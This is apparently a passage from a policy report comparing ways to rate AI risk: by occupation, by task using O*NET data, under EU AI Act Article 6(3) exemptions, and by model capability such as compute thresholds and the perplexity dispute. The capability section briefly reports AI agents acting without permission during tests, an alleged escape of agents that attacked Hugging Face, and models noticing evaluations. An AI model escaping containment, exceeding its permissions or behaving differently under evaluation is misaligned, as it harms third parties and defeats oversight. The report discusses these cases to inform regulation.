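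Labour economists had the same difficulty when they estimated how many jobs machines could take over. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. According to Gao and Huang's *The atomic structure of work* (2026), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand, then trained a statistical classifier on nine O\*NET variables that describe obstacles to automation. Each occupation got one probability, and if it was above 70%, every job in that occupation counted as high-risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used survey data on what individual workers did, and estimated about 9%.

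Both figures measure automation, not harm, but they show how much the unit can move a result. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average automation risk of 75%. Rated as an occupation, it contributes 100 high-risk jobs. Now suppose 40 of the workers do mostly routine work, with a risk of 90%, while the other 60 spend more time with clients and have a risk of 65%. The average is still

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 65\% = 75\%,$$

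but only 40 jobs are now above the 70% line.

The total can also rise, because an occupation that averages 65% adds nothing to the first count even if some of its workers do very routine jobs. It fell in this case because many workers in the high-scoring occupations reported tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

A risk label also acts as a threshold. If a regulator switched from rating occupations to rating smaller units, such as tasks, the number of deployments labelled high-risk could change greatly even if nobody's view of the dangers had changed.

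Gao and Huang used AI models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 smaller steps. In the average occupation, about a third of the steps (not of the hours worked) were generic ones such as reviewing, documenting and following up. Generic steps can still carry serious risk. For example, a pharmacist may catch a fatal dose when reviewing a prescription.

One of their findings favours licences, at least over ratings based on what AI can do. In 2013 hands-on physical work ranked as the most exposed to automation and planning and design as the least, but the two have since traded places. They attribute part of this reversal to changes in what counts as automation with each era's tools. A label based on automatability can therefore go out of date within a decade, whereas a danger that licensing guards against, such as a fatal dose, is the same as it was in 2013.

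Legislators have noticed that occupations are mixed. Having reserved therapy for licensed people, the Illinois General Assembly divided up the therapist's own work:

| Work | May a therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | Yes |
| Keeping therapy notes and other client records | Yes, but with the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
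| Drafting recommendations and treatment plans | Only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Talking to clients therapeutically, making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions | No |

This answers much of the objection, but it does so by rating tasks. The occupation only tells the therapist which list to consult. The ratings are also debatable. Therapy notes get a lenient rating, although a note that omits a suicide threat could mislead the next clinician. Illinois bars therapists from using AI to detect emotions, even if they review the result. A California bill would have allowed it with a licensed professional's review and approval, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2026.

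### Dangerous work without a licence

Some dangerous work requires no licence. A hospital clerk who enters a drug allergy in the wrong patient's record can contribute to a death. The person who types up consent forms doesn't need a licence either. An importer's customs broker would need one, but the employee who checks suppliers against sanctions lists would not. A scheme based on licences would underrate the risk of AI that does any of these clerical jobs.

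Defenders of licensing can reply that a professional's duties extend to the people and tools they supervise. Under the final text of the vetoed California bill, given in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), a licensed professional who used AI would have been responsible for making sure that they and anyone they supervised used it appropriately. An employer that required or authorised the tool would have had to ensure that its deployment complied with the law. If the employer required the tool and a violation resulted solely from a feature the professional could not control, the licensing board could not have punished the professional.

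That last provision matters because a therapist in a large clinic rarely chooses the software. The Illinois law has no such exception, and a therapist who uses AI must keep full responsibility for everything it produces. The Vermont General Assembly made prohibited use of AI a form of unprofessional conduct, which puts the professional's licence at risk. The California version seems fairer, and it gives employers a reason to examine a tool before they impose it on staff. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly.

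Supervision by a licensed professional can cover a good deal of clerical work. The hospital clerk works alongside clinicians who could take responsibility for the records, and a clinical trial has an investigator, usually a doctor, who is responsible for obtaining patients' consent. But a professional who could check one assistant's drafts may not be able to check the hundreds a machine produces each day. And at the importer, the person who screens suppliers may report to a compliance manager who has no licence either. In that case, sanctions law still holds the company liable for its mistakes, but no licensed professional has duties that could extend to the software.

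## Classifying by decomposed task

Most occupations mix dangerous and harmless work, but an accident usually happens during one particular task. This suggests rating risk by task, so that a hospital would need safeguards for AI that updates allergy records but not for AI that orders stationery.

### The case for labelling tasks

Task labels can cover dangerous clerical work that needs no licence, and they treat the same work alike whoever does it. For example, customs brokers do tariff coding, but Singulariki's *Check import or export documentation to determine cargo contents*, a page on a website that republishes O\*NET data, also lists it as a task of cargo and freight agents. If either picks the wrong code, the importer pays the wrong duty.

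Labelling each task separately also saves reviewers' time. Suppose the medical-device importer's assistant writes 1,000 documents a month, of which 990 are internal emails and meeting summaries and 10 are consent texts for trial patients. If a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing everything takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees. Reviewing only the consent texts takes five hours. A company that had to review everything would probably give up the tool or let its reviewers skim, so labelling by task might also protect patients better.

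Tasks are also easier to test than jobs. A company can run a tariff-coding assistant on last year's shipments and count the wrong codes. There is no comparable test for the whole job of customs brokerage, which, according to O\*NET OnLine, includes maintaining relationships with brokers in other ports.

### How O\*NET breaks down a job

Labeling tasks requires a list of them, and most researchers start with O\*NET. It describes each occupation through task statements written for that occupation, such as the 24 for customs brokers. O\*NET also links these statements to "Detailed Work Activities", generic descriptions that several occupations can share. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* explains that each detailed activity belongs to exactly one broader, intermediate activity.

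| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 923 | Customs brokers |
| Task | 18,796 | Classify goods according to tariff coding system |
| Detailed Work Activity | 2,087 | Examine product information to ensure compliance with regulations |
| Intermediate activity | 332 | Examine materials or documentation for accuracy or compliance |

Despite its name, a Detailed Work Activity is more general than a task. In the release that Gao and Huang used, O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 23,850 links between tasks and activities, or about 11 tasks per activity. A single task can also involve several activities.

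O\*NET, which was not designed for rating risk, rates individual tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. Respondents rate how serious an error would be only for the occupation as a whole (for customs brokers, 30% answered "serious"). A task-level risk scheme therefore needs harm scores from another source.

### Gao and Huang's scores

Gao and Huang had AI models produce such scores for all 2,087 activities. Each model received a bare activity, such as "Examine crime scenes to obtain evidence", and rated what current AI could do:

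- 3 if a language model can do the activity without other tools.
- 2 if it needs add-ons such as web search or file reading.
- 1 if an IT department would have to connect it to older systems or hardware.
- 0 if it needs a person, for example because it involves complex physical work or a critical moral or legal decision.

The consequence scale runs from an easily fixed typo (1) through an incorrect internal email (2) and the loss of a client (3) to legal action or a major safety incident (4). The top score (5) covers danger to life, loss of a licence and bankruptcy. The scale largely measures harm to the business. An error that bankrupts the company scores as high as one that kills a patient, while an error that deprives a stranger of a month's benefits could score low if the stranger is unlikely to sue.

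Gao and Huang averaged the four models' scores, rounded them to whole numbers and converted each pair of scores into an automation index between 0 and 1:

| What AI can do | Consequences 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They describe the intermediate values as rules of thumb. The ranking of occupations hardly changed when they used a looser and a stricter version of the table, correlating with the original at 0.99 and 0.98. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the table's exact values, but it doesn't show that the consequence scores are right.

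The scores may be too low to use as risk labels, for two reasons. First, averaging across models can hide high scores. If the models give an activity 5, 5, 4 and 3, the average is 4.25, which rounds to 4, so the activity does not get the automatic zero even though half the models gave it the top score. Second, Gao and Huang chose not to raise the scores to match those of their risk experts, who had rated the most disputed activities 0.35 points higher. They argue that the table already penalises risk and that a higher score would penalise it twice. This makes sense for an automation index, but a regulator who used the consequence scores directly as risk labels would not have the table's penalty to make up for the lower scores.

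Gao and Huang give a task with more than one activity the lowest index of any activity in it. They draw on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one failure can ruin the value of a whole process. In their example, a task has four trivial text activities with an index of 1 and one physically or legally fatal activity with an index of 0. The task's index is therefore 0, and a person has to stay involved. Averaging the activities would give 0.8, a score implying that AI could nearly take over.

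To get from tasks to an occupation, however, they take an average weighted by each task's importance to the job:

$$\text{Occupation index} = \sum_{t} w_t \times \min_{d \in t} \text{AI}(d),$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of task $t$ and $\text{AI}(d)$ is the index of activity $d$. An occupation with nine tasks at 1 and one at 0, all equally important, would score 0.9. The dangerous activity can thus veto the automation of its own task but has little effect on the score of the job. For a forecast of how much of a job AI might take over, that is reasonable. It would be a bad way to decide whether the job contains anything dangerous.

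A low occupation index isn't a sign of danger either. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score zero. For surgeons, the reason is at least partly that mistakes can harm patients, but for dishwashers it is presumably that a language model can't do the physical work. A risk label should use the consequence scores before they are combined with the capability scores.

### Average or worst task?

On the consequence scale a higher score is worse, so the equivalent of Gao and Huang's rule is to take the highest. Suppose the importer's emails and summaries each score 2 and the consent texts score 5. Averaged over the month's 1,000 documents, the assistant scores

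$$\frac{990 \times 2 + 10 \times 5}{1000} = 2.03.$$

By this measure, the assistant is barely riskier than one that only writes emails. The company could lower the assistant's score by having it write more emails, without reducing the danger to the trial patients. Under a worst-task rule, the assistant scores 5 no matter how many emails it writes.

In real occupations too, an average can hide a task where the risk of using AI exceeds the reward. Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, had six AI models rate all 609 O\*NET tasks in computer occupations for risk and reward, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Risk was the harm that using AI would add, compared with an expert working alone. Reward was the time or money it would save, after subtracting the effort of checking its output. Document management specialists' tasks averaged 3.74 for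 reward and 2.69 for risk. But for one of their 23 tasks, security surveillance over how documents are processed, copied and stored, the risk exceeded the reward. That task ranks eighth by weight, so it is not a marginal part of the job.

Chawla and colleagues used averages because any other rule would require assumptions about how tasks depend on each other in a particular workplace. They acknowledge that this makes their results an optimistic baseline. They also weighted tasks by frequency, importance and relevance. Weighting by frequency suits an estimate of total harm over a year, since a common task offers more chances for error. But it can make a risk label misleading, because emergency work tends to be rare and would get little weight.

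Their "risk" also differs from stakes because it combines likelihood with severity and assumes that an expert works with the AI. A deployment without an expert could therefore be much more dangerous than its score suggests. One advantage of the measure is that it isolates the danger AI adds. Some work is dangerous whoever does it, and a regulator of AI might reasonably care more about the added danger.

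Six human reviewers fully agreed with 92.6% of the risk ratings they checked, but they saw the models' scores and a summary of the reasoning before they responded, and people often accept a plausible number they are shown. In Gao and Huang's study, experts scored the activities blind, and their scores correlated modestly with the models' scores. This blind comparison is probably the better guide to how far people and models agree about harm.

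A worst-task rule has the opposite weakness, which is that one mistaken score can raise the label of a whole job. Suppose an assessor wrongly gives the top score to 5% of harmless tasks, independently of one another. If all 24 of a customs broker's tasks were harmless, the chance that at least one would still get the top score is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

If each occupation took the rating of its riskiest task, most occupations would be rated high-risk, and splitting jobs into finer tasks would add to their number. In the debate over automation, switching the unit from occupations to tasks cut the estimated share of jobs at high risk from 47% to 9%. The rule for combining task ratings can affect the result as much as the choice of unit.

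Supporters of task labels can avoid much of this problem by not combining the labels. The importer can review its consent texts but not its emails without giving the assistant an overall score. It needs a combined label only for safeguards that cover the whole assistant, such as rules on who can log in or whether the assistant can send documents without approval.

Keeping the labels separate works as long as errors stay within one task, but they often don't. Suppose the assistant summarises a clinical report for internal use and later drafts the consent text from that summary. If the summary leaves out a side effect, the consent text probably will too. Summarising the report should therefore get a higher label than summarising the Monday meeting, even though both might appear on a task list as "summarise documents".

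### One description, different stakes

O\*NET's generic activities are particularly bad at separating tasks whose errors have different consequences. Singulariki lists five tasks under the activity *Examine product information to ensure compliance with regulations*, including tariff coding and, for regulatory affairs specialists, reviewing adverse drug reactions and filing reports on them. A wrong tariff code may cost an importer money, but a missed drug reaction could leave patients taking a dangerous medicine. Gao and Huang scored activities, so both tasks get the same consequence score from this activity.

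Scoring tasks would separate these two, but ordinary task names can still be too broad. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) sorts uses of AI into three tiers of harm to give more weight to bias where it matters most. It puts translation in the middle tier, but adds in a footnote that medical translation would belong in the top one, and acknowledges there that the tiers involve subjective judgement.

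Splitting the work into smaller steps does not necessarily make the classification more informative. Gao and Huang, who split activities this way, also grouped the resulting steps by similarity of wording. One group contained steps with words like "inspect", "examine" and "review". When they divided that group, they found that it combined monitoring physical equipment, with an average automation index of 0.03, and data analysis, with an average of 0.60. Wording was a poor guide to what AI could do, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide to harm, since a step such as "check the figures" could refer to drug doses or lunch orders.

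A better approach is to split the work but keep its context. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) rated each activity together with the task it came from. They separated diagnosing a heating system, which takes reasoning, from repairing it, which takes physical work, but kept both tied to heating systems. With this method, tariff coding and drug-reaction reports could get different scores even though they share an activity. Three AI models can rate all 23,850 activity-task pairs for under $100. But Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated the reasoning, physical work and legal restrictions involved, and left the consequences of failure for a later paper.

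### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

The EU AI Act avoids some of this trouble by making a system's task relevant only after its purpose has matched a listed use. By then the assessor knows that the work concerns, say, asylum or school admissions. The provider can then remove the system from the high-risk class if the system performs one of four kinds of task. These exemptions do not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product-safety route.

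The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line in its draft guidelines:

| Exemption | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
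| Preparatory task | Finding legal provisions and internal guidance for a benefits official | Recommending how to decide the claim |

**Narrow procedural tasks** include changing the format of data and sorting it into fixed categories. In the Commission's visa example, a system can scan an application's documents, file them in folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents, suggested next steps or labelled some material "less useful". Scoring and ranking are not procedural either, because they involve judging what matters. This seems right, since an official with 200 applications and little time will probably start at the top of the list.

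To count as **improving finished human work**, the AI must be used after a person has completed an activity and reached a result. It can clarify or check the result but must not replace it. The Commission notes that legislators deliberately chose the word "improve" instead of "review". An improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected.

The exemption for **detecting decision patterns** allows AI a larger role. A system might find grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern, which could lead someone to change a grade. But the original assessment must be complete before the AI is used, and a person must properly review the case, including the evidence behind the first decision, before changing anything. The AI can explain the discrepancy but cannot propose a new grade.

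**Preparatory tasks**, such as indexing and searching, happen before the assessment, whereas narrow procedural tasks can also happen during it. The output of a preparatory task can give general information to an official, but not a recommendation about the particular case or an evaluation of it.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability, health or performance at work. An AI system that finds hiring decisions that depart from a company's usual pattern might qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission contrasts this with a customs authority's system that uses data such as the route and the description of the goods to assess whether consignments break the rules. That system is not profiling, because it evaluates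 goods, not people. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either.

The profiling rule has a large effect because many of the listed uses involve evaluating people. It leaves the exemptions mostly for clerical work around a decision. It also gives some protection regardless of how far the AI is from the final decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before selling a system, a provider must document the system's purpose, the listed use it matches, the exemption relied on and why the system does not involve profiling. According to the May draft, the provider must also register the system in an EU database, where customers can check which systems have relied on an exemption. Authorities can ask for the assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and impose penalties for deliberate misclassification. A provider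 cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting a high-risk system into exempt parts. But the Commission's list of what the assessment should contain does not include an error rate or an estimate of how an error would affect people.

### Does distance from the decision make a task safe?

That omission reflects a deeper weakness in the exemptions, which treat a task as low-risk based on its form and its distance from the decision rather than on what would happen if it went wrong. The Commission's draft allows no separate assessment of harm, so a system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even though "certain risks might remain". The exemption for preparatory tasks can apply in any field, so a tool that indexes asylum files could get the same label as one that indexes applications for a vocational course.

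One of the Commission's examples shows how this could go wrong. The Commission suggests that an AI system that detects incomplete forms, so that the authority can return them, could be performing a narrow procedural task. But if the system wrongly marks a complete benefit application as incomplete, the applicant gets the form back and might miss a deadline and go without money for weeks, although no official has refused or even considered the claim.

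The legal search tool in the table could cause less visible harm. If it fails to find the provision that entitles someone to a benefit, the official may refuse the claim in good faith, and nothing in the file would show that a provision was missing.

The Commission would reply that the conditions cannot be read in isolation. The exemptions are for systems that do not materially influence a decision's outcome, meaning they do not affect its substance, and the Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly with this in mind. Under Recital 53 of the Act, the possible impact of a preparatory task's output on the later assessment should also be very low. An authority could therefore refuse the exemption for a search tool that officials rely on to find the law.

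On this reading, a task's distance from the decision is evidence, often good evidence, that an error will probably do little damage. If AI files a third-grade application with the fifth-grade ones, whoever opens it will probably notice. Requiring a full conformity assessment for every program that sorts files would be excessive, since clerks have long made the same kind of error without being assessed this way.

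This reply is persuasive when the AI works properly but weaker when it fails. A search tool leaves the substance of the decision to the official if it finds every relevant provision, but it influences the substance if it misses one. A risk rating should be mainly about failures, but the conditions are based on what the provider intends the system to do, which does not include missing relevant provisions.

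Legislators could add a failure test to Article 6(3), like the one the Act already has for safety components. A task would then be exempt only if a wrong output was unlikely to change the outcome without anyone noticing. Sorting applications by grade would usually pass. The search tool would pass if officials also looked up the law themselves, and the form checker would pass if a person confirmed each rejection before the authority sent it. Providers would have to learn more about how their customers work, which would make the exemption more expensive to use.

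The extra work seems worthwhile for tools that many offices share. A program that misinterprets one kind of form will wrongly return applications in every office that bought it, while a clerk who makes the same mistake affects only one office.

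## Classifying by model capability

Errors in a shared tool affect every office that buys it, and a single general-purpose model may underlie thousands of such tools. Some regulators therefore rate the model by its capabilities, before anyone has decided how to use it.

### One check for thousands of products

Some dangers barely depend on the deployment. A model that can talk a novice through making a nerve agent can do so inside a homework tutor, a shopping bot or the medical-device importer's office assistant. Someone who wants a nerve agent will use whichever has the weakest safeguards, so the tutor's educational purpose does little to reduce the risk. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires such abilities in training, that every system built on it inherits them, and that no single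 application reveals them.

Testing the model once is also far cheaper than testing every product built on it. If a proper test of weapons-related abilities costs $2 million and 40,000 companies build on the model, a single test by the developer costs $50 per company. Hardly any of those companies employ people who could run the test, and they would all be testing the same model. The developer can also respond better to a bad result, by retraining the model or restricting access to it.

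AI models can cause harm before there is a deployment to rate. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the state alleges that hundreds of agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days. A model under test has no customers, so a scheme based on uses, occupations or tasks has little to classify.

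Model capability has also influenced politicians. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a marked shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Legislators want a trigger that a company can check before it finishes training, when nobody can yet test the model fully. They have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Engineers estimate it for a standard language model with a rule of thumb:

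$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

That is just under the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Doubling the parameters would put the model over it. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Developers of designated models must test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

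California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Few other jurisdictions have comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

However, compute measures only what goes into training a model, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations in one year would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ two years later. A model with that ability could then fall below California's threshold, although the danger would be the same.

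Something like this seems to have happened already. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, and in many cases far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there cautioned that the very strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

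Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53, since a company needs only one model above the compute threshold to count as a frontier developer. But duties that attach to a particular frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. California could lower its threshold to include them, though the law would then also cover a growing number of older, inefficient models with no special capabilities.

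### What developers test for

Companies' own safety frameworks define dangerous capabilities directly instead of using a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

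A developer might test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 5 of 50 unaided novices succeed and 20 of 50 do so with the model, the model has quadrupled the success rate. The framework still has to specify how large an increase is too large, preferably before anyone sees the result.

Frameworks can have more than one level. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI called a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needed safeguards before release, while a Critical one needed them during development too. These labels describe what a model could do if nothing stopped it. The importer might safely use a model rated High, because the developer has added filters that block weapons questions. (The filters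 could get in the way if the importer's devices include test kits for dangerous pathogens.)

Classifying by capability depends on the tests, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has pointed out. One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. The problem is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that specialises in measuring AI abilities, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

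Companies also write these thresholds themselves and largely judge whether they have crossed them. Governments have begun to require some openness about this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite the political turn against regulation, on requiring developers to publish their frameworks.

### Rating the company instead

In their 2025 proposal, published by Carnegie, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest that regulators classify developers. A rule could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research, whatever the size of each model.

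The news from Anthropic strengthens the case for company-level rules. Such a rule would apply whether a particular Claude model took $10^{26}$ operations to train or a fifth of that. It would also cover work that never reaches customers. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published data included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of its strongest public model. A scheme that assesses models only at release would not yet cover such a model, even though staff might already be using it to build its successor.

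Some of the measures that developers now publish describe the company rather than a single model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power.

Legislators have so far preferred to supplement compute with company size. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. ArcaMax reported that a federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, used the same figure for large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, which the state laws do not. That exemption looks unwise because a well-funded laboratory can train a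 dangerous model long before it sells anything. Research spending would be a better measure of its size.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three substantial bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

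| Bill | Who would test the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

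The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, which partly addresses the concern about unreleased models. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

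Checking models takes far fewer inspectors than checking deployments, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. But if the inspectors can't keep up, the check fails for every deployment at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that a requirement of this kind can be enforced only to the extent that the responsible agency has the staff and tools to assess every frontier release. It also suggested that, with so few laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

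Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Its limits on growth would also need an agreed way to measure how capable a model is, which the bill's supporters can't take for granted.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

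$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

OpenAI measures its models' loss, where lower is better, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, which means its average uncertainty was about equal to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. When loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone.

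Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the amount of compute stays the same. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted OpenAI's figures with a line that fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. At the new rate, loss would fall by another 0.23 during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the models that began to solve open problems. The new rate rests on less than a year of data and may not last, but a law that sets a fixed loss threshold could become outdated very quickly.

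Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss should not be the only limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses, an improvement that came after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern on a larger scale in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being nearly three years apart.

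Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue despite such a cap. It compares 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At a fixed perplexity, the models still gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If this held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It could well do less, since developers would put more money into whatever the cap left out.

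Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and only one of them seems to be near the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, but each laboratory also tests on its own private code, so an outside evaluator would need a common test text that no developer had seen.

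A developer could also make its model's score worse on purpose. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model doesn't always get the better score, even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose one model gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and assigns 99.9% probability to every answer it gives, while another gets 90 right and assigns 90% to each. The less accurate model has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.35, because the five confident mistakes greatly increase the other model's loss.

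A more basic problem for risk classification is that a loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any particular harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Loss could still be useful for deciding when to run the expensive tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which seems a better use for it than deciding the label.

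### Capability and behaviour at work

Someone rating an ordinary deployment needs to know how the model will behave there, and general capability is a rough guide at best. An index that merges many benchmarks can give the same score to two models with different strengths, and the score is approximate. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 at 152 on its index, with a range of 149 to 157. That score doesn't measure how often the model would leave a side effect out of a consent text or falsely report finishing a sanctions check.

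A better model can make a deployment riskier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra should make fewer mistakes at such work, but its score suggests it would still make many. If the importer trusts Astra enough to let it file customs forms without review, more mistakes may reach the authorities than before.

Capability thresholds are most likely to exempt smaller, cheaper models, which are the ones a small company is most likely to buy. Being exempt does not show that a model can be trusted with consent texts.

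Large differences in capability surely matter, since a much weaker model will make more mistakes at most office work. However, a small model trained for one job can do that job well.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that this is the wrong test, because thresholds such as $10^{25}$ operations are meant to catch catastrophic misuse, not to predict clerical errors. This is a good reply, and the laws support it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A defective consent form that harms one patient falls far short of that definition, and a model below the compute threshold may still write one.

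But accepting this reply means losing some of the benefit of checking upstream. If a model tends to omit side effects when it summarises clinical reports, it may do so at every company that uses it for consent forms, and the injuries could total far more than 50 without counting as a single incident. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to count. A developer could test for omitted side effects once on behalf of all its customers, just as it tests whether a model helps with weapons, but thresholds for catastrophic misuse give it no reason to do so.

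## Classifying the whole deployed system

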